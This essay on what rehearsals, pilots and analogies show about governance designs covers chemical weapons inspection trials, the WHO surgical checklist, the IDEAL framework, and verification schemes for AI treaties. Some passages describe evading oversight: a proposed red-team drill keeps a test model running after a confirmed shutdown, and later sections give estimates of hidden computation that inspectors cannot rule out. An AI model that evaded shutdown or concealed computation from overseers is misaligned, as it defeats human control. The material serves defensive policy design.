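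The fears about secrecy proved manageable. When the inspectors asked about guards or staff numbers, the escort declined to answer because the questions had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The German government recommended covering maps, switching off computers and shielding classified components, so that inspectors could enter sensitive rooms without learning much. It also found that inspectors would need their own support staff to seal the exits, and that the treaty would have to define what the accusing country's observer was allowed to see and ask.

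Germany's conclusion about detection was more optimistic than the trial justified. The report states confidently that a short inspection could clear a depot of suspicion with sufficient certainty, but it doesn't mention planting any dummy weapons for the inspectors to find. A team that always reported finding nothing would have passed the same trial. The inspectors also explained their detection equipment without using it, and the report recommends testing it in practice.

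### Random selective access

Britain went further by choosing sites where it had real secrets to protect. According to Hansard (1990), the government wanted to test whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security, and to learn lessons for the negotiations. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990), written by the British delegation's technical adviser, draws on six of these practice inspections.

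In the early practice inspections, the hosts made the inspectors argue for every small increase in access. Sometimes the inspectors won a long argument over a building and found it empty, which made them more suspicious. This would be hard to predict from a draft treaty, where a host who gives away as little as possible seems to be protecting secrets well.

The British then devised random selective access. At an air base that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20% of the storage bunkers to enter, then covered the sensitive features inside while the inspectors waited. At a site that made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them. According to Cooper, even the nuclear scientist among the inspectors could not work out the building's purpose.

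Cooper thought this free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of the zones, but the arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose the inspectors choose eight of forty zones.

| Zones that contain chemical weapons | Chance that the inspectors choose at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

The method would probably expose a large stockpile, but a host who kept everything in one zone would escape detection four times out of five. A government might still not accept a 20% risk of public exposure, so the method could be better at deterring cheating than at detecting it. But the British hosts weren't cheating, so their trials couldn't show how a cheating government would weigh that risk.

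### What the negotiators changed

The practice inspections affected the treaty. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that by late 1991 the draft included managed access and Britain had proposed adding random selective access. Managed access lets a host limit what inspectors see as long as it finds another way to show that it is complying. The final text, signed in 1993, lists the methods a host may use. They include removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a percentage of the buildings, all of which Cooper had described.

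The draft also gained a separate annex on confidential information. France had proposed the annex in 1989, so it was not solely a result of the trials, but Greco used the trial results to suggest improvements. According to several trial reports, secrecy problems were much easier to solve when inspectors and hosts cooperated.

The rules also address Germany's worries about exits and observers. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving a site while they wait to enter, and the host decides how much of the site the observer sees. But the host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them in, which is a considerable retreat from "any time".

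### The inspection that nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on April 29, 1997. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member can ask the head of the treaty's organization for a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not. No government did so in the treaty's first twenty-five years.

Challenge inspections went unused despite preparation and suspicion. Britain was still holding exercises for an incoming inspection in June 1999, according to Hansard (1999). Governments also repeatedly accused one another of violations, but they used other procedures.

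In every practice inspection, the organizers had already decided to hold one. To start a real inspection, a government must publicly accuse another, perhaps using intelligence it doesn't want to reveal, and risk finding nothing. Ministers may fear that outcome more than they fear the violation. The threat of inspection may also have deterred some governments from cheating, in which case the power was useful without being used. The record doesn't show which of these explains why the power went unused, and more exercises wouldn't show it either.

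Routine inspections have a much fuller record, which shows another limit of rehearsal. By mid-June 1999 inspectors had completed more than 500 in 29 countries. Smithson, who interviewed people involved, describes some petty obstruction in the United States. At one early inspection the team had brought the wrong electrical adapter. American officials would not lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby store, because a store-bought adapter was not approved equipment. Another time, officials turned equipment away because the paperwork and the label used different names for the tape that sealed it.

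The Americans had invented the challenge inspection and had carried out at least four trial inspections of their own. Cooper had advised hosts to build up goodwill by granting reasonable requests without fuss, and people taking part in a trial have every reason to follow that advice because they want the treaty to look workable. The officials who later admit foreigners to a weapons depot may not have been at the trial, and may see the inspectors as opponents. Some of Smithson's sources are anonymous and she is a severe critic of American policy, but she also reports that both sides admitted mistakes and that the Americans became more helpful at some later inspections.

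### Tabletop exercises for AI

A tabletop exercise takes an afternoon, whereas a world network of seismographs takes decades to build, and few governments will spend that long preparing to regulate AI. In the exercise, the organizers describe an emergency as it unfolds, and officials explain what they would do at each stage.

CISA, the agency whose cyber reporting rule is years behind schedule, has run such exercises for AI. In June 2024, more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. A second exercise, held in September 2024 at Scale AI's San Francisco headquarters, was about an incident in financial services. CISA used both to write a playbook, published in January 2025, which explains what information companies can voluntarily share with the agency and what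 the agency will do with it.

The exercises produced a practical playbook and involved the department that would run the halt scheme. But the playbook contains instructions, not records of how long participants took to recognize the incident or how often they disagreed, which is the sort of information that made the 1991 seismic test so useful. The companies had volunteered to attend and were discussing voluntary cooperation, so nobody had to give an order that a company would want to resist.

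Simulations can cover years of decisions instead of hours. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies competing to develop more powerful systems. Its facilitators reported in 2024 on 43 games run over four years. They found that races between players tended to be destabilizing and that cooperation was important for avoiding catastrophe. Such a game can reveal moves that a law's designers had not considered. But it is poor evidence of how often those moves would succeed, because what happens after each one depends on the facilitators and the rules.

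Many AI papers include something like a test that nobody has carried out, such as Ortega's imagined phishing attack or the threats that Tallam traced on paper. These are useful for preparing a rehearsal, but no official has yet had to act.

DHS could cheaply run a more informative exercise on the halt order by giving four duty officers, in separate rooms, the same twenty incident reports. Some reports would describe a real loss of control and others an ordinary software fault, all with important details missing. The organizers would record each officer's decision and how long it took. If all four agreed on only 40% of the reports, as the seismic data centers did on their events, Congress would have a good reason to rewrite the definition of a covered incident before passing the bill.

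The organizers could then add a red team. Its lawyers would try to write reports that satisfy the law while telling the department as little as possible. Its engineers would try to keep a copy of a harmless test model running after the company had confirmed a shutdown. A prize for success would help, because no one in the German and British trials gained by fooling the inspectors.

### Which claims a rehearsal can support

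Of the six claims that a proposer might make, rehearsals support the first three best.

| Claim | Support from a rehearsal |
|---|---|
| Coherent | Strong, because people who have to follow the rules soon discover where they conflict or run out |
| Buildable | Strong if participants use the real equipment at close to full size, as in the third seismic test |
| Operable by real staff | Good for routine work, much weaker for decisions that could end a career |
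| Resistant to evasion | Weak, unless someone is rewarded for cheating successfully |
| Effective | Very little, because the harm is simulated or absent |
| Accepted as legitimate | Some, where a trial calms a specific fear such as the loss of secrets |

The type of rehearsal matters a great deal. Five years of continuous seismic data are far more useful than an afternoon tabletop exercise, and an official who cites "a successful exercise" should have to specify which kind it was. The seismologists also had the unusual advantage of practicing on thousands of real earthquakes, whereas an AI halt agency would have to invent nearly all of its emergencies.

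Those exercises should begin earlier in the sequence of events than inspectors' exercises usually do. The test ban and the chemical weapons treaty both have well-rehearsed inspections that depend on a political decision nobody has rehearsed. In the halt scheme, the Secretary of Homeland Security makes that decision, so the Secretary should take part in person and take a call from the company's chief executive insisting that it was a false alarm.

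## Whether success in a trial lasts at scale

A design can pass a rehearsal and then a trial with real consequences, yet do much less good once everyone has to use it. Surgeons have an unusually full record of this because they tested an organizational rule in a few hospitals, spread it around the world and then measured the results again.

### Nineteen items on one page

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in June 2008, according to *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgical center in Nepal. The checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points. At "sign in", before the anesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and check for allergies and likely breathing problems. At "time out", before the first cut, the surgeon, anesthesiologist and nurse agree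 on the patient, the site and the procedure, and each say what could go wrong. At "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, they check that no sponge or instrument is missing and discuss the recovery.

A competent team would do most of what is on the checklist anyway. It mainly requires three professions to stop and talk to each other, which makes it more like a governance rule than a medical treatment. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* (Abdel-Rehim, Morritt and Perks, 2011) describes the form that its authors' Nottingham hospital used before the checklist. That form dealt mainly with paperwork, and a junior doctor often did the initial checks on the ward, away from the operating team.

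The WHO tried the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, some rich and some poor. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for 3,733 patients followed before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 followed afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Neither change is likely to be due to chance. But the fall in deaths is based on only roughly 56 deaths before and 32 after, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on without the checklist.

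Adoption was very quick. The WHO launched the checklist before the study was published in 2009, and the patient safety agency for England and Wales told every hospital to use it by February 2010, 20 months after the launch. Administrators at a large hospital in Santiago, Chile, made it standard in September 2009. By 2012 more than 3,900 hospitals in over 122 countries had registered their intention to use it, according to Delgado Hurtado, Jiménez and colleagues (2012), in *Acceptance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist among surgical personnel in hospitals*. Only about 1,800 of them reported using it routinely in at least one operating room.

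### The results at scale

Ontario introduced checklists in all its acute care hospitals, and researchers compared about 109,000 operations before adoption with 106,000 afterward. After they adjusted for differences between the patients, the risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The reported significance level (p = 0.13) implies a 95% confidence interval from a slight rise in deaths to a fall of about a fifth. If the checklist caused the whole difference, it would prevent one death in every 1,700 operations, a very good result for a one-page form. But the interval excludes a fall close to that in the eight hospitals, where deaths nearly halved.

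Scotland's results were much better. Researchers there used records of all admissions to acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014, including millions of surgical patients. Surgical mortality fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals adopted the checklist, 0.069 points a year while they were adopting it, and 0.019 points a year afterward. The researchers associated the checklist with a 37% relative reduction in deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely cause. But the checklist was part of a national safety program, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the program's other changes to surgery. Three researchers from the eight-hospital study, including its lead author, also worked on the Scottish one.

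Several smaller studies compared patients before and after adoption. They counted deaths over different periods, so the rates are not comparable between rows.

| Setting | Patients or operations | Deaths before | Deaths after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 609 before, 1,818 after | 4.3% | 5.8% | No |
| Auckland, New Zealand | 9,475 before, 10,589 after | 4% | 3% | No |
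| An Australian hospital | 21,306 over five years | 1.2% | 0.92% | Yes, after two to three years |
| Santiago, Chile | 29,250 matched pairs | 0.82% | 0.65% | Yes |

Qaiser and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, including all of these, and concluded that the checklist significantly reduces both deaths and complications. They say that all 13 reported on mortality and 12 found a decrease, but their own table gives a result for deaths in only nine studies, five of which found a significant fall. They describe Auckland's decrease as significant, although the table gives a p-value of 0.40. They also credit the eight-hospital and Ontario studies with well-executed randomization, but both were before-and-after comparisons, and none of the 13 studies was a randomized trial. The review is useful for the results in its table, which are more reliable than its conclusion.

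### Why the gains differed

A hospital can adopt a checklist without its staff doing the checks. In *Surgical checklists*, O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013) surveyed 107 operating room staff at an Irish hospital that used its own version. Surgeons, anesthesiologists and nurses mostly agreed strongly that the checklist made patients safer. But they most often answered "strongly disagree" to the statement that everyone stops and listens during it. Anesthesiologists complained that it often came while they were busy with the patient's airway. The hospital had given presentations about the checklist but no formal training.

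The Nottingham audit of only 90 patients found something similar. Staff used the new form in every operation but recorded a time out in only 80%, so an administrator who counted forms would have reported perfect compliance. Use can also decline. O'Connor and colleagues cite a French hospital where it dropped from 88% to 76% in the first year.

A study of 6,714 patients at five British hospitals suggests that completing the checklist matters. Complications affected 11.2% of patients whose teams completed it and 16.9% of other patients, although death rates did not differ. The comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, because teams may skip it when an operation is urgent and the patient is already in danger. In the Nepalese audit, staff had not filled it in for 38% of emergency operations. Box-ticking is still the best-supported explanation for the checklist doing less good in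 ordinary use than in a trial, though none of this evidence comes from Ontario.

The eight hospitals may also have been unusually keen. A hospital that agrees to try a new procedure probably has managers who want it to succeed, and staff may be more careful when researchers visit to collect data. None of the 13 studies tests this explanation directly, but a small American study shows how much training for a checklist can matter. Among earlier patients, 23.6% had an adverse event. The rate was 15.9% when teams had been trained but did not use the checklist, and 8.2% when they also used it. About half of the improvement therefore appeared with training alone. The 8.2% is only about six of 73 patients, so the exact split means little, but a government that requires the checklist without the training shouldn't expect the full effect.

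Outcomes at some hospitals were already improving before the checklist arrived. At Auckland City Hospital, one of the original eight, a longer study found that outcomes improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the checklist was introduced in November 2007. Patients spent one more day alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after surgery, but the trend could account for much of that. A simple before-and-after study can't separate the checklist's effect from such a trend. In their Chilean study, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*, Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues (2016) matched each patient treated after adoption with a similar one treated before. Matching deals with differences between patients, but not with better drugs or nursing in later years. Scotland's study is stronger on this point because its researchers measured the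 earlier trend and found it almost flat.

The Ontario study covered only the three months before and after each hospital's adoption, and staff may need longer than that to learn a new routine. The Australian result fits this explanation, since the fall in deaths became clear only after two to three years. But a longer study also gives other improvements more time to affect the figures. Readmissions and septic shock also became more common at the Australian hospital over the same period. In Scotland, deaths fell fastest during adoption, which is hard to reconcile with a long delay.

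Lacassie and colleagues offer another explanation, that the checklist may help most where care has more room to improve. This seems plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The eight hospitals did have a death rate about twice Ontario's, but the Chilean hospital started with a rate close to Ontario's and improved, while the Swiss one started with a much higher rate and did not. Death rates are also a crude measure of the quality of care, because they depend partly on how sick the patients are. Testing the explanation properly requires a better measure.

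The checklist probably saves lives where teams carry out the checks, but many fewer than the eight-hospital study implied. WHO officials could have learned more by introducing it in stages. If hospitals in a country had started in a random order over two years, researchers could, at very little extra cost, have compared those already using the checklist with those still waiting.

### The IDEAL framework

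Surgeons had meanwhile been working on a general method for testing new operations. Unlike a drug, which is the same in every hospital, an operation depends on the surgeon's skill and changes as surgeons gain experience. A randomized trial of the first version could therefore test a technique that its inventor has already abandoned, but if the trial starts too late, surgeons may have already made up their minds. Surgeons have widely adopted some devices, including metal-on-metal hip replacements, before anyone recognized their dangers.

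The IDEAL framework, developed from meetings at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009, is meant to match the type of study to the maturity of a surgical operation. It is named after its stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) updated the framework and added preclinical work, such as tests on simulators or animals.

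| Stage | Question | Typical study | Typical number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | What is the new treatment, and why is it needed? | Report on the first use in a person | One to nine |
| 2a. Development | Is the technique stable enough for others to copy? | Small study that follows patients forward, usually in one hospital | A few tens |
| 2b. Exploration | Has anyone dealt with the problems that could ruin a randomized trial? | Study in several hospitals, or a small feasibility trial | Often over 100 |
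| 3. Assessment | How does it compare with current practice? | Randomized trial in several hospitals, if feasible | Enough to detect a worthwhile difference |
| 4. Long-term study | Are there rare or late harms, or changes in use or quality? | Registry | Everyone eligible |

At stage 2a, surgeons are supposed to report every case in order and note when and why they changed the technique. Others can then avoid repeating a change that hurt someone. The stage ends when the surgeons no longer intend to make major changes.

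Stage 2b is the least familiar, and Hirst and colleagues give a good example of it. In a study at 20 centers, women with fibroids chose between two kinds of surgery and focused ultrasound treatment. Complications and short-term recovery differed so much that doctors could not have been undecided about them, so neither would have worked as the main outcome of a randomized trial. Quality of life after six months was so similar that a trial would have needed an enormous number of patients to detect a difference. That left recurrence after treatment as a question that a trial could answer, and the researchers learned this before running an expensive trial on the wrong question.

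By these standards, the eight-hospital checklist study was at about stage 2b. It showed that different hospitals could use the checklist and gave an early estimate of its benefit. England and Wales then moved to universal use without a randomized comparison.

### How surgeons use the framework

Few surgical innovations have gone through every stage under the IDEAL name, just as few IETF standards reach the top level. Olivier, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation*, reviewed 104 studies that followed the framework. Of these, 41 were at stage 2a, but only five were at stage 3 and one at stage 4. The count exaggerates the problem, because surgeons also run randomized trials without mentioning IDEAL. But McCulloch, Feinberg and colleagues, in *Progress in clinical research in surgery and IDEAL*, point out that surgeons can still advance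 their careers by publishing reviews of their own past cases, which are quick, cheap and mostly exempt from the approvals that a forward-looking study needs.

Most of the studies that Olivier and colleagues reviewed involved about the right number of patients for their stage, but some did not. One team described a study of 37 patients as stage 1. Another labelled each part of its work one stage too high, calling a simulation stage 1, its first three patients stage 2a and the next 15 stage 2b. About a third of the stage 2a studies reported no changes to the technique, although recording changes is the main purpose of that stage. It seems more likely that surgeons made changes without recording them than that they needed none.

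In *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, Ota, Smith and colleagues (2020) found 14 original studies that cited IDEAL. Six had tried to match their work to an IDEAL stage, and the review judged that five of them had done so correctly. The sixth labelled an animal study as early work on people. The larger problem was that the other eight cited the framework without really using it.

Mislabelling a study's stage can affect patients as well as statistics, because the stage helps determine what approval the study needs. Richards, Cousins and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation*, found that 12 of 48 studies reported no ethical or institutional approval, and another five said they did not need it or had not obtained it. None of the 48 defined terms such as "new" or "innovation", and some described the same procedure as both new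 and established. Richards and colleagues suggest classifying procedures by how much is known about their risks instead of by how new they are. This classification would be harder to manipulate, because a surgeon can describe almost any change as small.

### An AI version

In *From scanner to scalpel* (September 2026), Saini, Jassar and colleagues proposed IDEAL-AI, a version of the framework for medical AI. It has the same stages but drops the typical patient numbers. Developers may have trained a program on millions of old scans before any doctor uses it on a patient, so by numbers alone it would look like a mature treatment. Researchers would instead justify the size of each study by the program's intended use, how common the outcome is, and how many types of hospital and patient they need to cover.

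IDEAL-AI also sharply separates developing a program from using it in care. In the development stage, researchers can train and test the program on past records. They should then, if possible, run it on current patients without showing doctors the results. The exploration stage begins when doctors start to use it. Saini and colleagues want this boundary because a program that does well on past scans may do worse with another hospital's scanner, or doctors may trust it too much.

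Their example is a program that outlines brain tumors before surgery. Developers usually report how closely its outline overlaps with an expert's. A program could score well on that measure and still make a small error next to the part of the brain that controls speech. Researchers would therefore look separately at errors in such places, then at how often surgeons correct the outline, and then at whether patients have more of the tumor removed or suffer new disabilities. They would set the thresholds for continuing or stopping before tuning the program.

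The comparative trial would use a locked version, so that nobody could improve the program halfway through. After adoption, hospitals would have rules for when to stop using the program or return to an earlier version, and each major update would go back to the appropriate earlier stage. These changes are sensible, particularly the last. But IDEAL-AI is itself a conceptual design, and the tumor example is only an illustration. Experience with the original framework suggests that researchers will cite IDEAL-AI more often than they follow it.

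### A pilot of an audit scheme

IDEAL can also help classify pilots outside surgery. *Plans to accelerate innovation in health systems are less than IDEAL* notes that innovations are introduced without control in other fields too. In an AI audit scheme, a trial on models with planted faults would resemble preclinical work if it took place before certificates had any consequences. An auditor who revises the method after each of the first few real audits would be at stage 2a. A pilot with real consequences, in which several firms apply a settled standard to several developers, would be at stage 2b.

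Even a very successful pilot would therefore not answer the stage 3 question, because it would not show whether audited models cause less harm than they would without audits. A regulator could test this by bringing developers into the scheme in a random order, as the WHO could have done with hospitals. Hirst and colleagues list this method, called a stepped wedge, among the options for stage 3.

Suppose 10% of unaudited models turn out to have a serious fault after release, and audits would halve that share. A simple comparison would need about 430 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. There are far too few frontier models for that, so the regulator would have to include smaller ones or measure something more common, such as faults that developers fix before release. The second option is easier but measures the harm that the law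 is supposed to prevent less directly.

The regulator should start any measurement before the scheme becomes compulsory. Scotland's researchers could estimate the earlier trend only because hospitals already had years of records. A comparison group would also help, as Scotland's non-surgical patients did. For audits, the comparison group might be models just too small for the law to cover, provided developers don't start building models of that size to avoid the audit.

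After adoption, the regulator should record how the scheme changes as well as what it achieves. Surgeons watch for "indication creep", in which doctors gradually use a treatment on patients it was never tested on. Buyers could similarly rely on a certificate for uses it doesn't cover, for example by treating approval of a customer service chatbot as evidence that it can give medical advice. The regulator should also track how long auditors spend on each model, whether new auditors get the same training as the first ones, and how much the model has changed since its audit. It should publicly report unwelcome side effects, such as long delays to security fixes.

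Counting the certificates issued would be as uninformative as counting completed forms was in Nottingham. It would be better to keep sending auditors models with planted faults, without warning, after the pilot ends. If auditors caught nine in ten of these faults during the pilot but only six in ten two years later, the regulator could investigate before they missed a real one.

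## Whether a record in one field counts in another

Governments that want to limit AI by treaty have no pilot to study, so their advisers study nuclear plants and chemical factories, where international inspectors have worked for decades. This is evidence by analogy, which Ortega also used for every part of the incident regime. Such evidence is strong only if what made a design succeed in the old field is also present in the new one, and no difference between the fields would stop the design from working.

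Police test drivers' breath for alcohol because alcohol passes from the blood into the breath in a fairly steady proportion. A breath test for tiredness would have nothing to measure, although tired drivers also cause crashes and the police could stop them at the same roadblocks. Cannabis leaves traces in saliva, but they can outlast the drug's effects, so a positive saliva test is weaker evidence of impairment.

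### Counting plutonium and counting chips

Proposals for AI treaties often borrow the routine inspection of declared sites from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that a nuclear plant measures all its material and sends the agency a list of the types, amounts, forms and locations, which the agency compares with its own findings. This works because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material (the IAEA uses 8 kilograms for plutonium), and anyone who takes that much from a declared plant leaves a shortage.

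Krawec's equivalent for a data center is a confidential list of its hardware, from AI chips to cooling systems. Chips are well suited to counting because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. A missing chip would leave a shortage, as missing plutonium does, so this part of the analogy is strong.

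The analogy fails because a chip inventory doesn't show what the chips are doing. A company could train a forbidden model without moving any chips, and its inventory would still balance. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem at enrichment plants, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but they can measure how enriched the uranium is and swab surfaces for stray particles. Computation leaves no similar residue to sample, and AI models have no agreed equivalent of an enrichment level.

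Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for chip use, in effect balancing hours instead of kilograms. For example, a data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that the declared jobs used 7 million of them, the operator can argue that the other 200,000 are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could check the records partly by re-running some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust.

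Power meters could provide another check, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found them weak on their own. On Nvidia A100 chips, power readings could in the worst case fail to rule out a hidden computation equal to 116% of the machines' declared capacity. An operator trying to deceive the inspectors could hide at least 41%. When the inspectors could also re-run the declared work, under the tightest restrictions considered, the largest hidden computation they could not rule out fell to 5.9%, which over a year is still about three weeks of the whole data center's work.

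Nuclear accounting has errors too. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the margin of error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The agency supplements its measurements with cameras and seals, and an AI inspectorate would likewise need several methods.

Routine inspection has also failed in a well-known case. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. Iraq was running a secret weapons program at the same time, and the inspectors discovered it only after the war. Governments later agreed on wider powers for the agency to look for undeclared activity. Hidden data centers would pose the same problem for an AI treaty, so anyone who cites the IAEA's record at declared sites should also cite Iraq.

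### Twenty-four IAEA tools

Krawec examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and looks for a counterpart to each in model development and in computing hardware. Krawec rates feasibility by how complex a tool is, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to set it up and how soon they could, and discusses three of the tools in detail.

| IAEA tool | Proposed AI version | Feasibility |
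|---|---|---|
| Open-source database, which collects news, research papers, company announcements and social media posts | A public database on AI models and hardware | High, because nobody's permission is needed |
| Voluntary reports, in which countries share more than they have to | Companies publish more about incidents, audits and tests | Medium, because companies have to be willing |
| Physical inventory of nuclear material | Confidential inventory of data center hardware | Low, because it needs an authority that can demand one |

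These ratings measure how easily someone could set up a tool, not how well it would catch a violator. The inventory is the only one of the three that a company would have to comply with, and it has the lowest rating.

The two easier tools also lose much of their value if another field adopts them alone. IAEA analysts check their assigned countries' declarations against a database that updates twice a day, and they spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for those countries. Krawec attributes the agency's effectiveness to this comparison of separate streams of information, and recommends that AI verification combine open sources, voluntary disclosures and third-party measurements. A public AI database would help researchers, but there would be little to check against it until companies have to make detailed declarations.

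Voluntary reporting has a similar weakness. A country that must report to the IAEA once a year may choose to report every month, and the agency can compare the extra reports with the compulsory ones. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, but they mostly choose what to include. Krawec suggests that governments could encourage fuller disclosure by warning of legislation. That might well work, but companies would then be disclosing to avoid regulation, which gives them good reason to leave out their worst results.

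### Ninety-nine mechanisms in 33 treaties

In April 2026, about 60 researchers and practitioners spent two days looking for lessons for AI in Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses the database's records of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 to work out what sort of inspectors an AI treaty would need.

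Treaties between two countries had them inspect each other in 95% of cases and used an institution's inspectors in 4.9%. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras, at eight to nine times the rate of governments that inspected each other. All ten clauses protecting satellites and other national surveillance from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-country treaties.

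Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate to continuously monitor things such as electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and to visit sites when something looked wrong.

The tenfold difference between 47.4% and 4.9% is less reliable than it looks. The percentages represent 18 of 38 mechanisms in the larger treaties and 3 of 61 in the two-country ones, and mechanisms in the same treaty are hardly independent of each other. Even in the larger treaties, more than half of the mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors.

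Andersson Sundén and colleagues' explanation is better evidence than the percentages. Two governments can inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. Even a treaty with 20 members would have 380 combinations of inspector and host. That reasoning also applies to AI because the problem comes from the number of countries, whatever they are inspecting. It wouldn't apply to a treaty between only the United States and China, for which the same data point toward mutual inspection.

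The database records what governments wrote into treaties, not what worked. For example, a treaty allowed challenge inspections for chemical weapons, but they went unused. A negotiator who copied the most common clauses could copy several that nobody has relied on. To find out what worked, researchers would need to add data on how often governments used each mechanism and how many known violations it caught or missed.

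Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections have gone unused because governments are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. This would remove the political decision to request an inspection, a step that inspectors' exercises have always skipped, but it could produce too many inspections. If a system checked 1,000 data centers every month and raised a false alarm in 1% of checks, inspectors would make 120 unnecessary visits a year. Members would probably soon ask for someone to review the alarms first, which would bring the political decision back.

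Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify three weaknesses in the analogy with AI. The most serious is dual use. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a model's ability is dangerous, which is much harder than detecting a nerve gas.

The difference in pay is easier to deal with. Inspectors for the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The chemical weapons agency also loses experienced people because it limits their employment to seven years. But it has only about 100 inspectors, and paying that many people $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. That is a lot for an inspectorate but not for governments trying to prevent a catastrophe. Many of the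 inspectors would be counting chips and wouldn't need to be senior engineers.

The last problem is that AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work. Eight kilograms of plutonium is also as dangerous as it was in 1997. Inspectors will still be able to count chips, but a fixed limit on computing power would become weaker as methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years the limit would allow a model that would originally have needed eight times as much.

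### What technical studies say is possible

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) rated examples of agreements by whether governments could verify them at the time and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
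| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that governments could already verify are mostly commitments to give something, while commitments to stop something depend on work that nobody had yet done. The change from "no" to "yes" for data centers is therefore a forecast, although Harack and colleagues made it under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that a country could spread a large training run over many small data centers.

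A data center's chips can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, according to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Some can also prove what code is running inside a protected area. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these features would withstand a well-funded government. They think that, in the meantime, giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology.

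*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use outside devices, one to record the data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These three need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. Baker and colleagues expect that it will still be possible to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they recommend pilots and red teaming.

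Estimates of how long this would take vary with the equipment. Harack and colleagues think specialists could design, build and install devices outside the chips in perhaps only several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor, which engineers could then add to existing chips. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research first.

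None of these estimates includes a long full-scale trial, which took the seismologists five years. The estimates are also not fully independent, because the three publications share authors. Scher is one of the Oxford study's many authors, and Miles Brundage helped write both that study and Baker's.

Each study also leaves something out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. It also does not cover consumer graphics chips, the most powerful of which are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a device that records a data center's network traffic, but does not cover undeclared computers. These limits are reasonable for a single paper, but someone has to check that the papers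 together leave no gaps.

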